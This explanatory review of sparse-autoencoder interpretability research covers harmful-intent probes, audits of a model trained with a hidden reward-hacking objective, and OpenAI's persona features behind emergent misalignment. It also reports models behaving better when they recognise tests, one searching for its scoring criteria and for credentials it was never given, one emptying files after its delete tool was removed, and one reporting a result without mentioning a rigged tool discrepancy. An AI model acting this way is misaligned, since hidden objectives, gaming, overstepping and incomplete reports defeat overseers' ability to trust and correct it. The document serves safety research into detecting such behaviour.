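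The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe, reading layer 20, scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution, where it misranked only about one pair in a thousand. AUROC measures only ranking, so a developer would still have to choose a cut-off and count the false alarms.

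Probes that used a single SAE feature were much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on validation data, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite. Two ways of choosing the features gave similar results.

The researchers worried that they were being unfair to SAEs, because their original ones, from DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection, had not been trained on the model's own chat replies. Fine-tuning these SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well.

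The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' rebuilt activations. These probes could use everything the SAE had kept, so any loss compared with a probe on the real activations came from information in the reconstruction error:

| SAE | Drop on training data | Drop on test data | Drop out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

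The losses were tiny on in-distribution data but much larger on out-of-distribution data. If the drops are in AUROC, like the main scores, using the original SAEs would lower the out-of-distribution score from 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe would then rank about one in twenty pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful example was an instruction, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could score well by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. As Smith and colleagues acknowledged, the clean-up probably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed. However,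 Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at the ordinary text to which a linear probe gave the highest scores.

The DeepMind researchers could not tell why the SAE probes had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would work poorly. The SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or they might represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the meaningful ones.

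The same post also describes a problem with using random features as evidence that SAEs are interpretable. A dictionary could contain a huge number of clear but rare features, plus a few unclear ones that are active all the time and account for most of the reconstruction. A random sample would then contain mostly clear features, even though most of the features active on any given prompt would be unclear. In the SAEs that the team examined for this problem, features that were active more often did tend to be less interpretable. The team therefore recommended weighting interpretability scores by how often each feature is active.

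### What DeepMind cut back and what it kept

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. It planned to work instead on comparing models with one another, on models deliberately trained to be deceptive, and on models that reason at length before answering.

The team kept SAEs as a tool and was particularly hopeful about using them to investigate unexplained failures in models. It said it might return to SAE research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made real progress on the method's core problems. It advised others to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on finding out why SAEs fell short in practice. It also saw promise in Matryoshka SAEs, a variant that reduced feature absorption. Absorption occurs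 when a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature has taken them over.

Smith and colleagues thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not call them useless or want everyone to stop working on them.

### Marks and Nanda on what the results meant

The decision set off a discussion on X, which Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, copied to the online forum LessWrong. Nanda explained that people had hoped SAEs would find things in a model that researchers didn't know to look for, represent concepts crisply and decompose a model completely. He still thought SAEs were promising for the first purpose and saw the study as a test of the other two.

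Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable features, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The experiment really tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought that was possible, but saw no strong reason to expect it.

Marks is right about the probes that used a few features. If harmful intent depends on a hundred concepts, a probe with 20 features must omit most of them, however good the SAE is. But his argument does not explain why probes did worse on the rebuilt activations. A perfect SAE would have no reconstruction error, so a linear probe would do as well on its output as on the original activations. The improvement from fine-tuning also suggests that at least part of the gap came from those particular SAEs.

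Marks also argued that a linear probe is not an interpretability method when researchers use it only as a classifier and ignore the direction it finds. On this view, when probes outperform SAEs, researchers should expect less from interpretability in general, not just from SAEs. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind researchers, largely agreed and said he had already become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole. The distinction matters for deciding what to research next, but not for a developer who needs to detect harmful requests and has good labels, because the probe needs less compute and is more accurate whether or not it counts as interpretability.

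Nanda replied that this study was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. He said that several practical tests had gone badly, that SAEs had known problems such as missing features and low sensitivity, and that their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding good uses for them should not be so hard. He conceded that his team disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent result deserved.

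The number of failures strengthens his case, especially since different groups found them in probing, steering and unlearning. But the tests are less independent than they look, because in nearly all of them the researchers named a concept in advance and often had labelled examples of it, which is where simpler methods are strongest. The failures are good evidence against using SAEs for everything, but much weaker evidence against using them to find concepts that nobody has named. Nanda accepted most of this. He thought SAEs were most useful for discovery and generating hypotheses, but was unsure whether that justified making them the field's central focus.

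Marks also saw a use for SAEs when researchers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. He estimated that unknown unknowns accounted for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value, and thought most of the value lay in cases like these. For instance, it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model that gives its own best answer from one that gives the answer its user expects. In earlier work, Marks and his colleagues had a classifier that wrongly relied on gender, and they removed the features that seemed related to gender without needing labelled examples of it. The DeepMind team had instead cleaned its data, which helped both kinds of probe and so removed any advantage SAEs might have gained by letting a person exclude misleading features.

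Marks acknowledged that simply deleting certain words had since worked well on his bias task, which made the result less impressive. He maintained that his method could still be valuable on harder problems. Another participant doubted that such problems would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability.

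## March 2025 to December 2026: practical uses and doubts about what the features are

Nanda and Marks both thought SAEs might still help researchers discover things about a model. Marks had just helped run an experiment on discovery, an auditing game that he and his colleagues at Anthropic described in March 2025. In the game, teams examined a model that other researchers had given a hidden objective.

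### Finding a hidden objective

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built the model. It was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such errors. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and hide that it was doing so.

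Four teams took part without knowing the objective, and three found it. Their methods included SAEs, prompts meant to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, without access to its weights or training data. The successful teams had other advantages besides SAEs, so the result does not show how much the SAEs contributed.

Marks acknowledged that semantic search, which finds text by meaning instead of exact words, turned out to be a good baseline for the game. It requires access to the training data but not to activations. He concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that interpretability of any kind has an advantage on fewer tasks than he had thought.

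Bricken and colleagues later gave the same audit to AI agents. An agent with an SAE could succeed if the SAE's training data included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed otherwise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw two possible problems here. The SAE might be little more than complicated semantic search, and SAEs might miss concepts that are rare in their training data or that a model pieces together from many documents.

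In May 2026 they repeated the audit with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA has two language models. One describes an activation in ordinary text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate rebuilding. An NLA does roughly what an SAE does, but it produces a paragraph of text instead of a list of active features. The researchers trained both an NLA and an SAE on generic data and gave them to an agent in various combinations with other tools.

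The sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not reliably help in any combination. It had features for individual errors, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting reward models. Agents with the NLA could find the objective even without the training data. However, the NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. The output of an NLA that read a later layer did not mention reward models.

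A developer that audits its own model can avoid the SAE's main handicap by training the SAE on all of the model's data, but it can also search that data directly. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further benefit.

### Explaining unexpected misalignment

The most convincing case for SAEs as a discovery tool came from OpenAI. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending crime, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning.

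Their SAE had 2.1 million features and took the middle layer's activations as input. They ran 44 test prompts through both versions of the model and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most. They then steered the original model with each feature separately and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The researchers suggested that the model learns many characters from its original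 training text, and that bad examples strengthen the characters most likely to have written them. On this account, the model's behaviour changes beyond code because such a character does more than write bad code.

The SAE feature led to this explanation and steering supported it, but some of the evidence did not depend on the SAE. OpenAI also trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by rewarding bad answers. Their written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or another character that was not ChatGPT.

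The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, about 300 examples out of 6,000, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The ordinary evaluation detected mild misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. With only 44 prompts, it can't show how the model with 5% bad data would behave in use, so the earlier signal could be a warning or a false alarm. The signal did seem to reflect a real problem in a model that OpenAI had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The feature was more active in that model, which also scored 0% on the main evaluation but had become more deceptive on other tests.

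Wang and colleagues said the work had made them more positive about SAEs, which had let them progress faster than simpler methods of studying activations would have. They also said the task had been easy, partly because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it at will and had prompts that brought it out. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so its effects stood out. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. A person reading the list might have noticed them, but the researchers did not know how to test which features mattered without a known behaviour to measure. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also largely removed the misalignment, without needing an SAE.

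*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. However, most of the features that changed greatly were unrelated to alignment, such as those for the layout of a conversation. The researchers sorted the features by hand before choosing about 30 per model to test by steering.

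### Studying whether models recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a September 2025 report on the model's safety and abilities, used SAE features to study this problem. Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one on scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, such as by deleting incriminating files. Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activations had grown most. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the features could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

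Anthropic then suppressed ten SAE features and four other directions that seemed related to test awareness, one at a time. It computed each of the four by subtracting the model's activations on one short prompt from those on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from the same sentence with "fictional" in place of "real". On 100 invented scenarios, the unaltered model mentioned the possibility of a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved:

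| Condition | Misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Ten random SAE features suppressed, one at a time | 0% |
| Directions related to test awareness suppressed, one at a time | 0% to 8–9%, mostly 5% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model | about 11% |

The random features served as a control, because strong steering can damage a model, and a damaged model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to test awareness. Their directions had the same length and caused no misbehaviour, so the content of the chosen directions seems to have caused it. The effect varied a good deal between tests. Misaligned actions rose to only a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model was also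 better aligned than its predecessor.

It is less clear that the study needed an SAE. The four directions built from pairs of prompts take almost no computation to make, and suppressing one of them caused the model to delete incriminating files it would otherwise have left alone. In a second experiment, with longer conversations, one direction from the SAE and one from a pair of prompts stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. Nanda cited this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods. The SAE's distinctive contribution came earlier, when it showed the growth of features for fakery without anyone having to specify that concept.

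### SAEs among other tools in 2026

Anthropic was still using SAEs in April 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. To monitor the model's training, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, and flagged transcripts in which the activation of one of them reached the top 1% of its normal range. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. This filtering addresses the old problem that a feature for lying can be active on a story about a liar.

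The monitoring found some misbehaviour. A feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another case, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active as it considered doing so. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model in this faulty training task might teach it to ignore restrictions. Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way, but never trained the model directly on feature activations. Such training could have made the features less reliable, as Mowshowitz had warned in 2024.

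For most of this monitoring, Anthropic started with a list of concepts and used matched examples of each to choose the relevant features. The same examples could be used to train linear probes, so the SAE has less of an advantage over simpler tools here than in open-ended discovery. But Anthropic also added features that researchers had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

Anthropic moved to other methods for measuring test awareness. In the Mythos Preview report, it used a probe and an activation verbalizer, the half of an NLA that describes activations in words. The model showed signs of awareness in 7.6% of its turns in simulated audits, mostly without saying so, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary internal use. The probe agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so neither is a settled measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Mythos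 5, describes a lighter check in which Anthropic used three probes and asked the model how realistic each conversation seemed.

Researchers also used SAEs to check NLA descriptions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool that Anthropic had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by tracing which SAE features influenced the answer, and found a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the tool had replied. Such checks are necessary because NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. They tend to be right about the theme of a text but wrong about specific names and quotations.

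Google DeepMind, which had cut back basic SAE research in March 2025, kept supplying SAEs to others. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, citing a surge of work using SAEs to study how models behave. The collection also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, so researchers can follow a computation through several steps. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the collection focuses more on chat models than the first did, and every SAE trained on a base model has a version fine-tuned for the matching chat model. The new SAEs use the Matryoshka method, which the team had thought promising in March.

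The team's own research changed direction. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead, because he saw no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task connected to safety, trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and turning to more complex methods only when those fail. This rule still allows researchers to use SAEs, but they have to justify the choice for each task.

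### Whether the features belong to the model

These uses leave open whether SAE features are the units in which a model computes. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data built from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be structured differently, so the figure does not carry over directly to language models, but it is a poor result on a problem with a known answer. The researchers also compared ordinary SAEs on real models with versions they had left partly random, and the partly random versions did nearly as well on common tests.

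In work that appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Heap and colleagues instead trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about its input. The same word produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for the word even though the network has learned nothing about it. High interpretability scores alone therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The scores that Anthropic reported in 2023 and 2024 compared features with neurons in the same trained model, not with features from a random model.

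Steering is better evidence, because it shows that a direction affects what the model does. But a feature's label may not predict the effect. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had not been given while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic found that turning the feature down stopped the search, but turning it up also reduced the search, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so a label that fits one version of a model may mislead researchers about the next.

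Another test is whether features predict what a model will do without steering. A commenter on DeepMind's harmful-intent study had proposed such a test, arguing that a model's own concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one behind the researchers' labels. An SAE that had found the model's concept would then match the labels poorly but predict the model's behaviour well. Anthropic ran a comparable experiment on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, with ten responses to each of 100 scenarios. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features for fake and fictional content predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. They appear to capture a small part of what determines the model's behaviour.

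Someone who uses SAEs for discovery can accept most of this. Replying to Marks on LessWrong, another commenter compared SAEs to clustering, a way of grouping similar data. Clusters can suggest useful ideas even if they don't match natural divisions in the data. Marks said he had always treated SAEs that way. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. The toxic persona feature fits his view, because OpenAI's explanation depends on the steering experiments and the models' written reasoning, and would still hold if GPT-4o represented the persona with several directions instead of one.

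This defence does not support enumerative safety, which needs the features to be both complete and faithful to the model's computations. It also means that SAEs have to be compared with every other source of hypotheses. The commenter who made the comparison with clustering was unsure that SAEs would beat methods that need only ordinary access to a model, or that avoid the large initial cost of training an SAE.
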